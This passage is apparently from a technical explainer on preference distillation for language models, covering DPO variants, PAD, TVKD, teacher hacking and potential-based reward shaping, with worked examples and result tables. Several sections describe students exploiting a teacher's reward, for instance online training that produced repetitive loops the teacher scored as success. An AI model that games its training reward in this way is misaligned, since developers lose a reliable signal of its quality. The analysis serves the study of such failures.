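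It also made some students' answers less varied. The share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts fell from 38.1% to 35.1% for the smallest student and from 71.5% to 67.2% for the middle one, but rose for the largest.

### Which problems affect preference training?

Preference data provides direct evidence only for the mistaken labels. The evidence for the runaway lengths, the loops and the failures of stronger teachers comes from mathematics, along with a few experiments on code and agents.

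Length-related problems are probably milder in preference training, because responses are usually far shorter than the limits of 10,000 tokens or more at which Li and colleagues' runs collapsed. Short responses also leave less room for the student's text to become unfamiliar to the teacher. But mismatched end tokens could cause problems on any subject, especially when the teacher and student come from different model families.

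When a model exploits the reward, the problem may be harder to notice in preference training than in mathematics, where a drop in accuracy reveals it. Preference tests usually rely on an AI judge, and a judge with similar preferences to the teacher's may reward the same faults. Developers can still track response length and repetition without a judge.

Most of the remedies would work without correct answers, because clipping, masking, the penalty and the warm start use only the two models' probabilities and text. The preferred responses in an existing dataset could also replace Stable-OPD's high-quality solutions.

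Some preference methods already include a similar penalty. In online AI feedback, the penalty comes from the reference model in the DPO loss. DPKD uses the teacher as the reference model, so its loss doesn't keep the student near its starting point. The basic form of GKD doesn't either, so both methods are more vulnerable to misleading teacher scores.

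## Why do a preference dataset and a teacher disagree?

Training on a fixed preference dataset avoids most of these feedback loops, because the student never generates its own training data. But a student that learns from both a dataset and a teacher has two sources of preferences, which can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

### Two rewards for one pair

The dataset reward is the reward that best explains the recorded rankings. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of annotators prefer response A to response B, then

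$$r_D(A) - r_D(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 70% of annotators prefer A, the dataset reward favors A by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

The teacher reward is the reward implied by the teacher's probabilities or judgements. To compute it, developers can use the teacher's log-probability for each response, average it over the tokens, or ask the teacher which response is better. These methods don't always agree. Gu and colleagues compared ways of asking, using about 2,500 pairs of responses that people had ranked. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model agreed with the human ranking 68.2% of the time when it picked the better response in a multiple-choice question, and 61.3% of the time when it judged separately whether each response was correct.

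### Where the two rewards part

Annotators disagree with one another. On the same benchmark, humans had an agreement score of 65.7%, below GPT-4's 69.2%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, but the dataset contains only one person's label for each pair. A teacher that always chose the majority's preference would then disagree with the labels on about 30% of pairs like this one, even though it was right about what most people prefer.

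The teacher may also have learned from preferences that differ from those in the dataset. If the annotators of its training data rewarded caution, it may rank a heavily qualified answer above a blunt one that the dataset marks as preferred.

Length is another common cause. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model to relabel a dataset of summaries, and the longer summary won in 61% of the pairs that differed clearly in length. In Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the Gemma teacher chose the longer response 65% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher 75% of the time. A teacher's total log-probability instead favors shorter responses, because every extra token lowers it.

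Habits of style have a similar effect. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026), which tests distillation on mathematics and code, points out that distillation discourages a valid solution when the teacher would have taken a different approach. The same probably applies to a good reply written in a different style from the teacher's.

Finally, a teacher may misjudge a response that is unlike anything it would write. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning guided a small student worse than a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained the same way. How well a teacher guided the student depended on whether its token scores separated the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The experiment measured correctness, not preference, but preference datasets pose the same difficulty because models other than the teacher usually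 wrote the responses.

### How a teacher term can reverse a ranking

A simple way to use both sources is to add the teacher's log-probability to the reward in the objective behind DPO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_D(x,y) + \alpha \log q(y\mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the teacher and $\alpha$ is the weight on its term. The exact solution has the same form as before, with the combined reward in place of the original one. The student's implicit rewards for A and B therefore differ by

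$$\hat r(A) - \hat r(B) = r_D(A) - r_D(B) + \alpha\log\frac{q(A\mid x)}{q(B\mid x)}$$

Suppose the teacher gives B a probability of 80% when choosing between only these two responses. Its log-probability is then higher for B by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A's implicit reward minus B's is 0.85 − 1.39$\alpha$, which reaches zero when $\alpha$ is about 0.61. Above that weight, the student's implicit reward is higher for B, although most annotators chose A.

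The table shows how often the student would choose A if the reference model gave both responses equal probability.

| Weight on the teacher, $\alpha$ | Difference in implicit reward | Chooses A, $\beta = 1$ | Chooses A, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 61% | 98.7% |
| 0.61 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | −0.54 | 37% | 0.5% |

$\beta$ affects how sharply the ranking reverses, but not where it reverses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a modest change in the teacher's weight takes the student from almost always choosing A to almost never choosing it.

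The threshold also depends on whether developers compute the teacher reward by summing log-probabilities over tokens or averaging them, so a weight that is harmless with one measure can override the dataset's preferences with the other. Suppose A has 300 tokens, B has 200, and the teacher's log-probability averages −0.5 per token for both. The totals are −150 and −100, so the teacher term is 50 higher for B, and a weight of 0.017 is enough to override the annotators. Averaging would remove this difference. If the averages were instead −0.50 for A and −0.45 for B, the weight on the averaged reward would have to reach about 17 to override them.

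Replacing the teacher term with a penalty on KL divergence from the teacher gives the same threshold in this example. The penalty also rewards entropy, which spreads the student's probability more evenly across responses without changing which one is most likely. Kwon and colleagues prove more generally that adding a teacher's log-probabilities to the reward can change which policy is best.

*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) drops the separate reference model and combines a reward with a penalty for diverging from the teacher. The solution is the teacher's distribution reweighted by the reward. In the example, with equal weight on both terms, the student would choose B 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the teacher. The paper proves that this solution never does worse than the teacher on the combined objective, which must be true because the student could always copy the teacher.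 If the reward is wrong, the student can still be worse than the teacher in practice.

### The case for the dataset

The main argument for following the dataset is that it records what people want, while a teacher only estimates it. Kwon and colleagues make this argument when they warn that a penalty pulling the student toward the teacher can undermine DPO's original purpose. A developer who collects preferences for a particular product presumably wants the student to follow them, even if the teacher learned different ones.

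This argument is weaker when a model ranked the answers. GPT-4 scored the answers in Zephyr's training data, so a disagreement between that dataset and a teacher is a disagreement between two models. The argument also depends on DPO passing on the dataset's preferences accurately, which it does not always do.

Even with perfect labels, the student can learn to favor a response more strongly than the annotators do. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, and the reference model already writes A 70% of the time and B 30%. Both implicit rewards still start at zero, so fitting the dataset's margin of 0.85 with $\beta$ at 1 raises the student's probability of A to 84%.

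*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for DPO and a broad family of related losses. Under mild assumptions about the data, if training improves the model on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must make the model worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. "Ideal" can mean producing each response in proportion to how many people prefer it. Developers who always want the most popular response may not mind if the model overshoots those proportions.

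### Overfitting to a single label

Fisch and colleagues describe a more serious problem. Most preference datasets contain only one or a few judgements per pair. If the only annotator chose A, the observed preference for A is 100%, and the Bradley-Terry margin that best fits it is infinite. DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the margin, so no finite margin is optimal for a sufficiently flexible model. A larger $\beta$ slows the widening but doesn't stop it.

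The gap can also widen while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose training makes the preferred response a thousand times less probable than under the reference model, and the rejected response a billion times less probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model's estimated probability that the preferred response wins rises from 50% to 80%, and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The lost probability must go to other responses, which may appear nowhere in the dataset.

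Fisch and colleagues analysed DPO on a toy language model that ignores word order. DPO moved probability from the preferred response to text that repeats a single token, the one that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. The preferred response lost probability faster when the two responses were similar. Real language models are far more complicated, but other researchers have also seen the probability of preferred responses fall during DPO.

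### Matching a reward model's margins

Fisch and colleagues' solution is to put a reward model between the labels and the student. They train the reward model on the preference dataset, then train the student so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \hat r(x,y_1) + \hat r(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

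If the reward model scores A higher than B by 0.85, the loss is zero when the student's implicit rewards also differ by 0.85. A student with a margin of 3 would have a loss of 4.6, and minimizing that loss would reduce the margin, whereas DPO would continue to increase it.

A reward model can give a sensible margin for a pair with only one label because it also learns from similar pairs. The student doesn't need the labels once the reward model is ready, so developers can add unlabelled pairs. They can also score all the pairs before training, and the reward model can be much larger than the student. Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the same policy as RLHF with that reward model if the pairs cover every possible response, though no real dataset comes close to this coverage.

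The teacher here is a reward model trained on the same preference dataset, so the method smooths the dataset reward without adding preferences from elsewhere. If most annotators favored long summaries for no good reason, the reward model will probably score them higher too.

To guard against a bad reward model, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models:

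$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

The student has to improve on the reference model under even the least favorable reward model in the set. Suppose one reward model gives higher scores to long summaries, another to short ones, and both to accurate ones. A student that only writes longer summaries gains nothing under the model that rewards short ones, but a student that writes more accurate summaries gains under both. Jia's online method similarly searches for a worst case, but it compares the student with the teacher rather than the reference model.

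The choice of reward models matters. A set that is too small may contain no good one, while a set that is too varied will penalise almost any change and keep the student close to the reference model. In practice, Fisch and colleagues train with a simpler loss:

$$\min_{r_i\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

For each batch, the student matches the reward model it already fits best. The forward KL term makes the student keep some probability on everything the reference model would write, which discourages it from giving the preferred responses very low probability.

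Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They used the same reward model to relabel the pairs and to judge the results. They built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, and the longer summary won in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set. The reward model tends to score longer summaries higher, so the hardest training sets were those in which the shorter summary usually won.

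When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version that matched reward margins beat DPO. The pessimistic version with five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, was generally the best in this range. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, matching a single reward model worked best. Adding only the forward KL term to ordinary DPO helped less than matching margins.

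The five reward models worked partly because the student often matched one with the opposite length bias to the student's training set. But the developers had to suspect a length bias before they could construct the subsets, and they might not think to do the same for flattery or a confident tone.

The benefit was small on a dataset of helpful dialogues, where Fisch and colleagues introduced no bias. With Gemini as the judge, the pessimistic version with several reward models beat the fine-tuned starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Compared directly with DPO, it won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%. The version that matched a single reward model tied with DPO, each winning 48.2% of the time.

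Later comparisons call the single-model method DDPO, and it hasn't always done well in them. When Kwon and colleagues reran it with a 1-billion-parameter student on two datasets, it scored 3.61 and 3.58 on MT-Bench, below DPO's 3.70 and 3.77. They describe the method as making the student's reward margin equal to the teacher's, which may be a stricter requirement than the original one. Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that a teacher's implicit rewards tend to be less accurate than those of an ordinary reward model.

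### Keeping the teacher's uncertainty

Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD), Gu and colleagues' method, avoids the conflict by leaving out the dataset's rankings altogether. It takes only the prompts from the dataset. The student writes four responses to each prompt, and the teacher's reward for a response combines two scores:

$$r_T(y) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{|y|}\log q(y\mid x) + \lambda \log p_{\mathrm{choice}}(y)$$

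Here $p_{\mathrm{choice}}(y)$ is the probability that the teacher picks response $y$ in the multiple-choice question. Gu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.8, so most of the reward comes from this score rather than the average log-probability.

The rewards then determine a probability for every possible ranking $\tau$ of the $n$ responses. Write $y_{(1)}$ for the response in first place, $y_{(2)}$ for the one in second place, and so on:

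$$p(\tau) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r_T(y_{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j\ge i}\exp\big(\beta\, r_T(y_{(j)})\big)}$$

The ranking is filled one place at a time. Each remaining response is chosen for the next place with a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have exponentiated rewards of 5, 4 and 1. The ranking A, B, C has a probability of 5/10 × 4/5, or 40%, while B, A, C has a probability of 33%. A method that keeps only the most probable ranking would train the student as if A were certain to rank above B. PAD trains the student to match the probabilities of all six possible rankings, so it learns that the teacher scored A and B similarly and both well above C.

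Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, but twelve can be ranked in about 479 million. Gu and colleagues therefore split twelve responses into three rounds of four, which cut training from 52.7 to 42.1 GPU-hours. The student's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.6% to 52.7%.

With four responses, PAD's 2-billion-parameter student gained 10.1 points, compared with 6.4 for the best competing method, which trains on a single ranking of all the responses. Without the multiple-choice question, PAD's gain fell to 2.0 points. The teacher's uncertainty therefore helped little unless Gu and colleagues also used this better measure of its preferences.

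The choice of teacher mattered even more. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, which scored 27.8% before training.

| Teacher | DPO on the teacher's rankings | PAD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 49.4% | 52.0% |

Switching from PAD to DPO lowered the score by 2 to 3 points, while switching from the Gemma teacher to the Llama teacher lowered it by about 18. The judge was a larger Llama model, so a bias toward its own family probably doesn't explain the Gemma teacher's advantage. These results support following a teacher if the teacher is good. But PAD has no human rankings to correct a bad teacher, and an AI judge may share the teacher's mistakes.

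### When the student copies the teacher's mistakes

It is hard to tell whether a student is learning a teacher's mistakes, because nobody has the true distribution of good responses. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, solved this by making one. They declared that a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, was correct by definition. The experiment had two stages:

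1. The oracle writes responses to a set of prompts, and both the teacher and the student fine-tune on them.
2. The student trains to match the teacher's token probabilities on a larger set of prompts, without any further contact with the oracle.

Throughout the second stage, Tiapkin and colleagues measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts that neither stage had used for training. They call it teacher hacking when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, the student would stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

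For example, suppose the oracle gives token A a probability of 0.6, the teacher gives it 0.8, and the student starts at 0.5. Each gives the remaining probability to token B. The table shows forward KL as the student moves toward the teacher.

| Student's probability of A | Distance from teacher | Distance from oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
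| 0.8 | 0 | 0.105 |

The distance from the teacher falls at every step, but the distance from the oracle falls and then rises. A developer who could measure only the distance from the teacher would keep training well past the point closest to the oracle.

In this example, the student starts out closer to the oracle than the teacher is, so copying the teacher will eventually do harm. More typically, the teacher starts out closer. Tiapkin and colleagues tested whether teacher hacking still occurs in that case, using teachers and students with 77 million, 250 million and 800 million parameters on summarisation, translation and instruction following. They measured distance from the oracle, not preferences or correct answers.

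Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's responses. In summarisation, with an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student, the student first moved closer to the oracle and then away from it, while its distance from the teacher kept falling, as in the table. The effect appeared with forward KL, reverse KL and a symmetric divergence. It was less clear for the smallest student. With the largest teacher, that student also drifted slightly away from the teacher on new prompts, which is ordinary overfitting.

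Teacher hacking took many passes through the data to appear. Training ran for 50 passes, but the student's distance from the oracle stayed stable when training stopped after one to three. Most preference distillation uses only a few passes, so it may end before teacher hacking begins. However, the summarisation experiment had 200,000 prompts, while some preference datasets have only about 7,000 pairs. Teacher hacking might begin sooner with a small dataset.

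### Fresh and varied responses

Generating new responses for every batch, with either the student or the teacher, prevented teacher hacking. The benefit therefore came from using new text, not from training the student on its own outputs.

Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety. To test this, they kept the number of fixed responses constant but used half as many prompts with two responses each, or a fifth as many with five each. For summarisation, the student approached the teacher about as quickly as before but ended up further from the oracle. The same happened for instruction following but not for translation, perhaps because its short sentences offered little variety to begin with. Enlarging the dataset by writing two or three responses to every prompt reduced the damage in all three tasks.

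Mixing newly generated responses with old ones also reduced teacher hacking. When the student wrote 10% of the batches during training and the rest came from the fixed dataset, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising. When it wrote half of them, teacher hacking disappeared. Developers could get much of the benefit of online training with a fraction of the computation.

Developers may also be able to detect teacher hacking without an oracle. When the student trained on new responses, its distance from the teacher on held-out prompts fell along a straight line on a log-log plot. With a fixed dataset, the distance departed from that line around when teacher hacking began. To use this as a warning, developers would need to know the expected line, for example from a short online run.

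### When fresh responses don't help

Fresh responses help the student learn the teacher's distribution, including any mistakes in it. In the two-token example, a student with unlimited fresh data would still end up at 0.8.

Online training can make matters worse if the student's writing misleads the teacher. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, call this "student-induced teacher hacking". When they trained students online on mathematics problems, the share of responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One response repeated the sentence "I hope it is correct" 149 times. When given text already in a loop, the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. After sixteen repetitions, the KL divergence between the student and teacher was 63 times lower, so the training signal scored the loop as a success.

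Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in their collapsed run, also on mathematics. They took responses from the initial student and compared the tenth that the teacher scored highest with the tenth it scored lowest. During training, the difference between the student's log-probabilities for the two groups shifted by about 26 in favor of the high-scoring group, compared with 0.07 in the successful run. The collapsed student had learned to distinguish responses the teacher scored high from those it scored low, even as its own responses got worse.

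These results don't necessarily contradict Tiapkin and colleagues, whose setup made loops less likely. Their responses were at most 256 tokens long, and both models had first trained on the oracle's text, so the student began by writing text the teacher could judge well. They also compared the models' full token distributions, while Cui and colleagues scored only the sampled tokens. Preference training is probably closer to Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment, since it usually uses similarly short responses and often begins with fine-tuning. But their teacher had learned directly from the oracle, whereas a teacher in preference distillation may have learned from people with quite different tastes, and generating more text would not reveal that difference.

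## Can a teacher's signal be added without overriding the dataset?

Adding a teacher's log-probability to the reward can lead a student to favor the response that most annotators rejected. To avoid this, Kwon and colleagues designed Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), which instead adds to the reward the change in the teacher's value estimate from one token to the next. Extra rewards of this form provably leave the best policy unchanged, but only if the value at the end of a response meets a certain condition.

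### Potential-based reward shaping

Developers who use reinforcement learning often add extra rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can teach the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding toward the goal but not penalising it for riding away. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, the program rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on one half of each lap and losing nothing on the other.

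Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a safe form of shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. TVKD sets $\gamma$ to 1, so it does not discount them. The bicycle then gets no extra reward for riding in a full circle, because it loses on the way back the potential it gained on the way out.

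Klassen's slides set out the proof. It starts from the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action after it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

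This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with $Q - \Phi$ in place of $Q$. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the value of every action at a given state, so the actions keep their order. With a KL penalty, the policy is a softmax over action values. The subtraction doesn't change the softmax, so every token keeps its probability.

Klassen points out that the most helpful potential is the true value function. Each action's immediate reward then reflects its long-term consequences, so a teacher's value estimate is a natural choice of potential.

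Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in general. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true even with certain kinds of knowledge about how actions change the state. Another kind of reward may still be harmless in a particular case.

### Why the final potential matters

When episodes end, the proof also requires the final state's potential to be zero. In the proof, shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, but a final state's value must stay at zero because nothing happens after it.

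Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens otherwise. Let $U$ be the total reward over an episode of $N$ steps, and $U_\Phi$ the total with shaping. The potentials along the way cancel, which leaves

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The learner's actions determine where the episode ends, so they can change the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ but not the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$. In Grześ's example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, shaping raises the first total to 1,000 and the second to 110, so the learner wrongly chooses the first state, which has the lower reward.

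Grześ solves this by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Any other constant would also preserve the policy if all final states shared it. According to Grześ, the 1999 paper considered the shaping rewards at goal states but not their potentials. Klassen includes the condition for a single final state in problems without discounting. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a final potential of zero as the only requirement on the potential in finite episodes.

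The condition matters for language models because a state is the whole text so far. Every finished response is therefore a different final state, and a teacher may assign each a different value.

### Reading the value from the teacher

TVKD uses a teacher already trained with DPO. It computes the value of each prefix, $V_\phi(s)$, from the teacher's logits using Rafailov and colleagues' log-sum-exp formula.

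Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and $\beta$ is 1. The value is 4.10 if all three logits are 3, and 3.00 if one is 3 and the others are −3. Kwon and colleagues therefore interpret the value as a soft count of the good options at that point.

The software has to keep the teacher's logits, not only its probabilities. Probabilities sum to one, so using their logarithms as logits would give a value of zero at every prefix when $\beta$ is 1. Kwon and colleagues computed the teacher's logits for the dataset's responses once, before training, and the teacher generated no new text.

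The meaning of a value is less clear after the response has ended. The teacher can still compute logits for a next token, even though none should follow. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem assumes that every finished response has a value of zero, so the question does not arise there.

### The TVKD loss

The extra reward for each token is the change in the teacher's value:

$$\psi(s,a) = V_\phi(s') - V_\phi(s)$$

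Kwon and colleagues add $\alpha\psi$ to the reward in the objective behind DPO, where $\alpha$ controls the teacher's influence. They then solve for the dataset reward and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO. With the reference model included, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TVKD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \alpha\Big[\sum_{t\in y_w}\psi_t - \sum_{t\in y_l}\psi_t\Big]\right)\right]$$

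The term that rewards the teacher's preferences has a minus sign before $\alpha$ because the student's implicit reward now represents the dataset reward and the teacher's term together. The loss subtracts the teacher's term from this implicit reward and fits what remains to the labels.

The teacher stays frozen, so the potential doesn't change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which applies shaping to the length of a model's responses, lists a fixed potential among the theorem's standard assumptions.

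### Why log-probabilities lack the guarantee

A teacher's log-probabilities for the tokens in a response add up to the log-probability of the whole response, so they don't cancel. This sum usually differs between the two responses in a pair. The sum of the teacher's logits usually differs too, so adding either signal can change the best policy.

The added reward must be a change in potential, and a single log-probability or logit is not. This holds even when the potential depends on the action as well as the state, an extension of shaping that *Calculus on MDPs* attributes to other researchers.

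A DPO-trained teacher's implicit reward for a token is the reward earned at that token plus the change in value. TVKD uses only the change in value, while ADPA uses both. If finished responses have a value of zero, as the theory assumes, the changes in value add up to the same total for every response to a prompt. The teacher's preference between two responses then depends entirely on the rewards that TVKD drops.

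### Testing the guarantee on two responses

Suppose the teacher gives a prompt a value of 6. As response A continues, the value goes to 8, then 4, then 5. For response B, it goes to 5 and then 7. The table shows the rewards that $\psi$ adds, first with the teacher's own end values and then with both end values set to zero.

| | Teacher's end values | End values of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Changes for A | +2, −4, +1 | +2, −4, −4 |
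| Total for A | −1 | −6 |
| Changes for B | −1, +2 | −1, −5 |
| Total for B | +1 | −6 |
| **A minus B** | **−2** | **0** |

If the end values are zero, the guarantee holds, but the teacher has no effect on training, not even on its speed. Both totals equal minus the value of the prompt, so they cancel in the loss, which becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, shaping can help without changing the total reward because the learner receives useful feedback along the way. *Length Value Model* describes its version as redistributing information from the end of a response over individual tokens. DPO can't benefit from this redistribution because its loss adds up the rewards for each response before comparing the totals.

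With the teacher's own end values, the teacher has an effect, but the guarantee fails. Write $V_\phi(A)$ and $V_\phi(B)$ for the values of the finished responses. At the optimum, the student's implicit rewards differ by

$$\hat r(A) - \hat r(B) = r_D(A) - r_D(B) + \alpha\big[V_\phi(A) - V_\phi(B)\big]$$

As before, suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, which gives a dataset margin of 0.85. Let $\alpha$ be 0.7, the value that worked best in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. The teacher's end values of 5 and 7 add −1.4 to that margin, so the student's implicit reward is 0.55 higher for B. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the student chooses A 37% of the time. Swapping the end values raises this to 90%.

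The teacher can therefore still override the annotators, most easily when they are closely divided. The table shows how much higher B's end value must be to reverse the ranking when $\alpha$ is 0.7.

| Annotators who prefer A | Dataset margin | Difference in end values that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.14 |

Part of the difference between end values may also be arbitrary, because the teacher's probabilities don't determine the level of its values.

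### Which version did the experiments use?

The paper's proof doesn't set the end values to zero, and it arrives at the same leftover term as Grześ, the final potential minus the starting one. The paper says this term depends only on the start and end states, not on the actions. But a language model's actions are the tokens of its response, so they completely determine the end state.

The next step of the proof has the same problem. It gives the shaped value of an action as $Q(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$ and concludes that the order of the actions is unchanged. But each token leads to a different prefix, so the $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ term can change the order. In Ng and colleagues' result, the shaped value is $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, without that term.

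One of the paper's derivations treats the last token separately, but its formula adds the teacher's value just before that token. If the end value were zero, the formula would need to subtract $\alpha$ times that teacher's value instead. The sums that lead to the loss then use the ordinary change in value at every position.

The experiments also suggest that the end values were not zero. Kwon and colleagues got clearly different students when they tried several potentials other than the teacher's value, and scores fell when the strength $\alpha$ was above or below 0.7. With end values of zero, all of these potentials would have dropped out and left the same loss, and $\alpha$ would have had no effect. They explain that too large an $\alpha$ can keep the student from fitting patterns in the dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a term that leaves the optimum unchanged.

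Kwon and colleagues published the method at NeurIPS 2025. In their slides, they repeat the claim that it preserves the best policy, arguing that the value depends only on the state. The slides do not cover end values.

### What the teacher changes during training

TVKD may still be a useful method without the guarantee. Write $M$ for the whole expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. For one pair, the update changes the student's parameters in the direction

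$$\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The label alone determines which response the update favors, and the teacher affects only the weight $\sigma(-M)$. Before training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, TVKD gives a pair a weight of 0.80 if the teacher's end value is 2 higher for the preferred response, and 0.20 if it is 2 lower. In this example, a pair on which the teacher's values match the label starts with four times the influence of a pair on which they contradict it.

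A reversal like the one in the example requires conflicting labels, either for the same pair or for pairs that the student treats as similar. If a pair has only one label, DPO keeps widening the margin regardless of the teacher's signal, which changes the strength of the updates. In practice, TVKD is DPO with a different target margin for each pair. This could help if the teacher's end values identify the more reliable labels.

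### Results on preference tests

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B as the student and Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher. Kwon and colleagues first fine-tuned both on about 10,000 instructions and responses, then trained the teacher with DPO. They ran the distillation on two preference datasets, DPO-MIX-7K and HelpSteer2, and left out HelpSteer2 pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness scores.

GPT-4o mini judged the results on a single-turn version of MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval, where each student's responses were compared with those of the ADPA student. SimPO, which also appears in the table, is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens.

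| Model | MT-Bench, DPO-MIX-7K | MT-Bench, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval, DPO-MIX-7K | AlpacaEval, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned student | 3.56 | 3.43 | 43.6% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 3.70 | 3.77 | 47.0% | 44.5% |
| SimPO | 3.65 | 3.75 | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| DCKD | 3.55 | 3.51 | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| ADPA | 3.73 | 3.57 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| **TVKD** | **3.97** | **3.98** | **52.2%** | **54.9%** |
| DPO-trained teacher | 5.74 | 5.63 | 73.1% | 72.9% |

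TVKD was the best student in every column. On MT-Bench, it closed 13% of the gap between the DPO student and the teacher with the first dataset and 11% with the second. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points. TVKD therefore clearly beat ADPA on HelpSteer2, but may only have tied with it on DPO-MIX-7K. Kwon and colleagues searched over six values of $\alpha$ and six of $\beta$ for TVKD, but report no comparable search for the other methods.

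TVKD also scored better on a reward model. With DPO-MIX-7K, it averaged −1.15, compared with −1.41 for DPO and −1.21 for ADPA. With HelpSteer2, it led DPO by only 0.04. The same reward model was used to select each student's checkpoint, though on separate prompts.

The gains on MT-Bench were smaller with other models. The table shows results with DPO-MIX-7K, where Kwon and colleagues compared only offline methods.

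| Teacher and student | DPO | SimPO | DCKD | TVKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Danube 500M | 3.21 | 2.96 | 2.84 | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 1B | 3.28 | 3.32 | 3.07 | 3.38 |
| Llama 8B, Llama 3B | 5.08 | 4.90 | 4.86 | 5.19 |

For the smallest student, TVKD and DPO were practically equal on MT-Bench, though the reward model rated TVKD much higher (−1.99 against −3.03).

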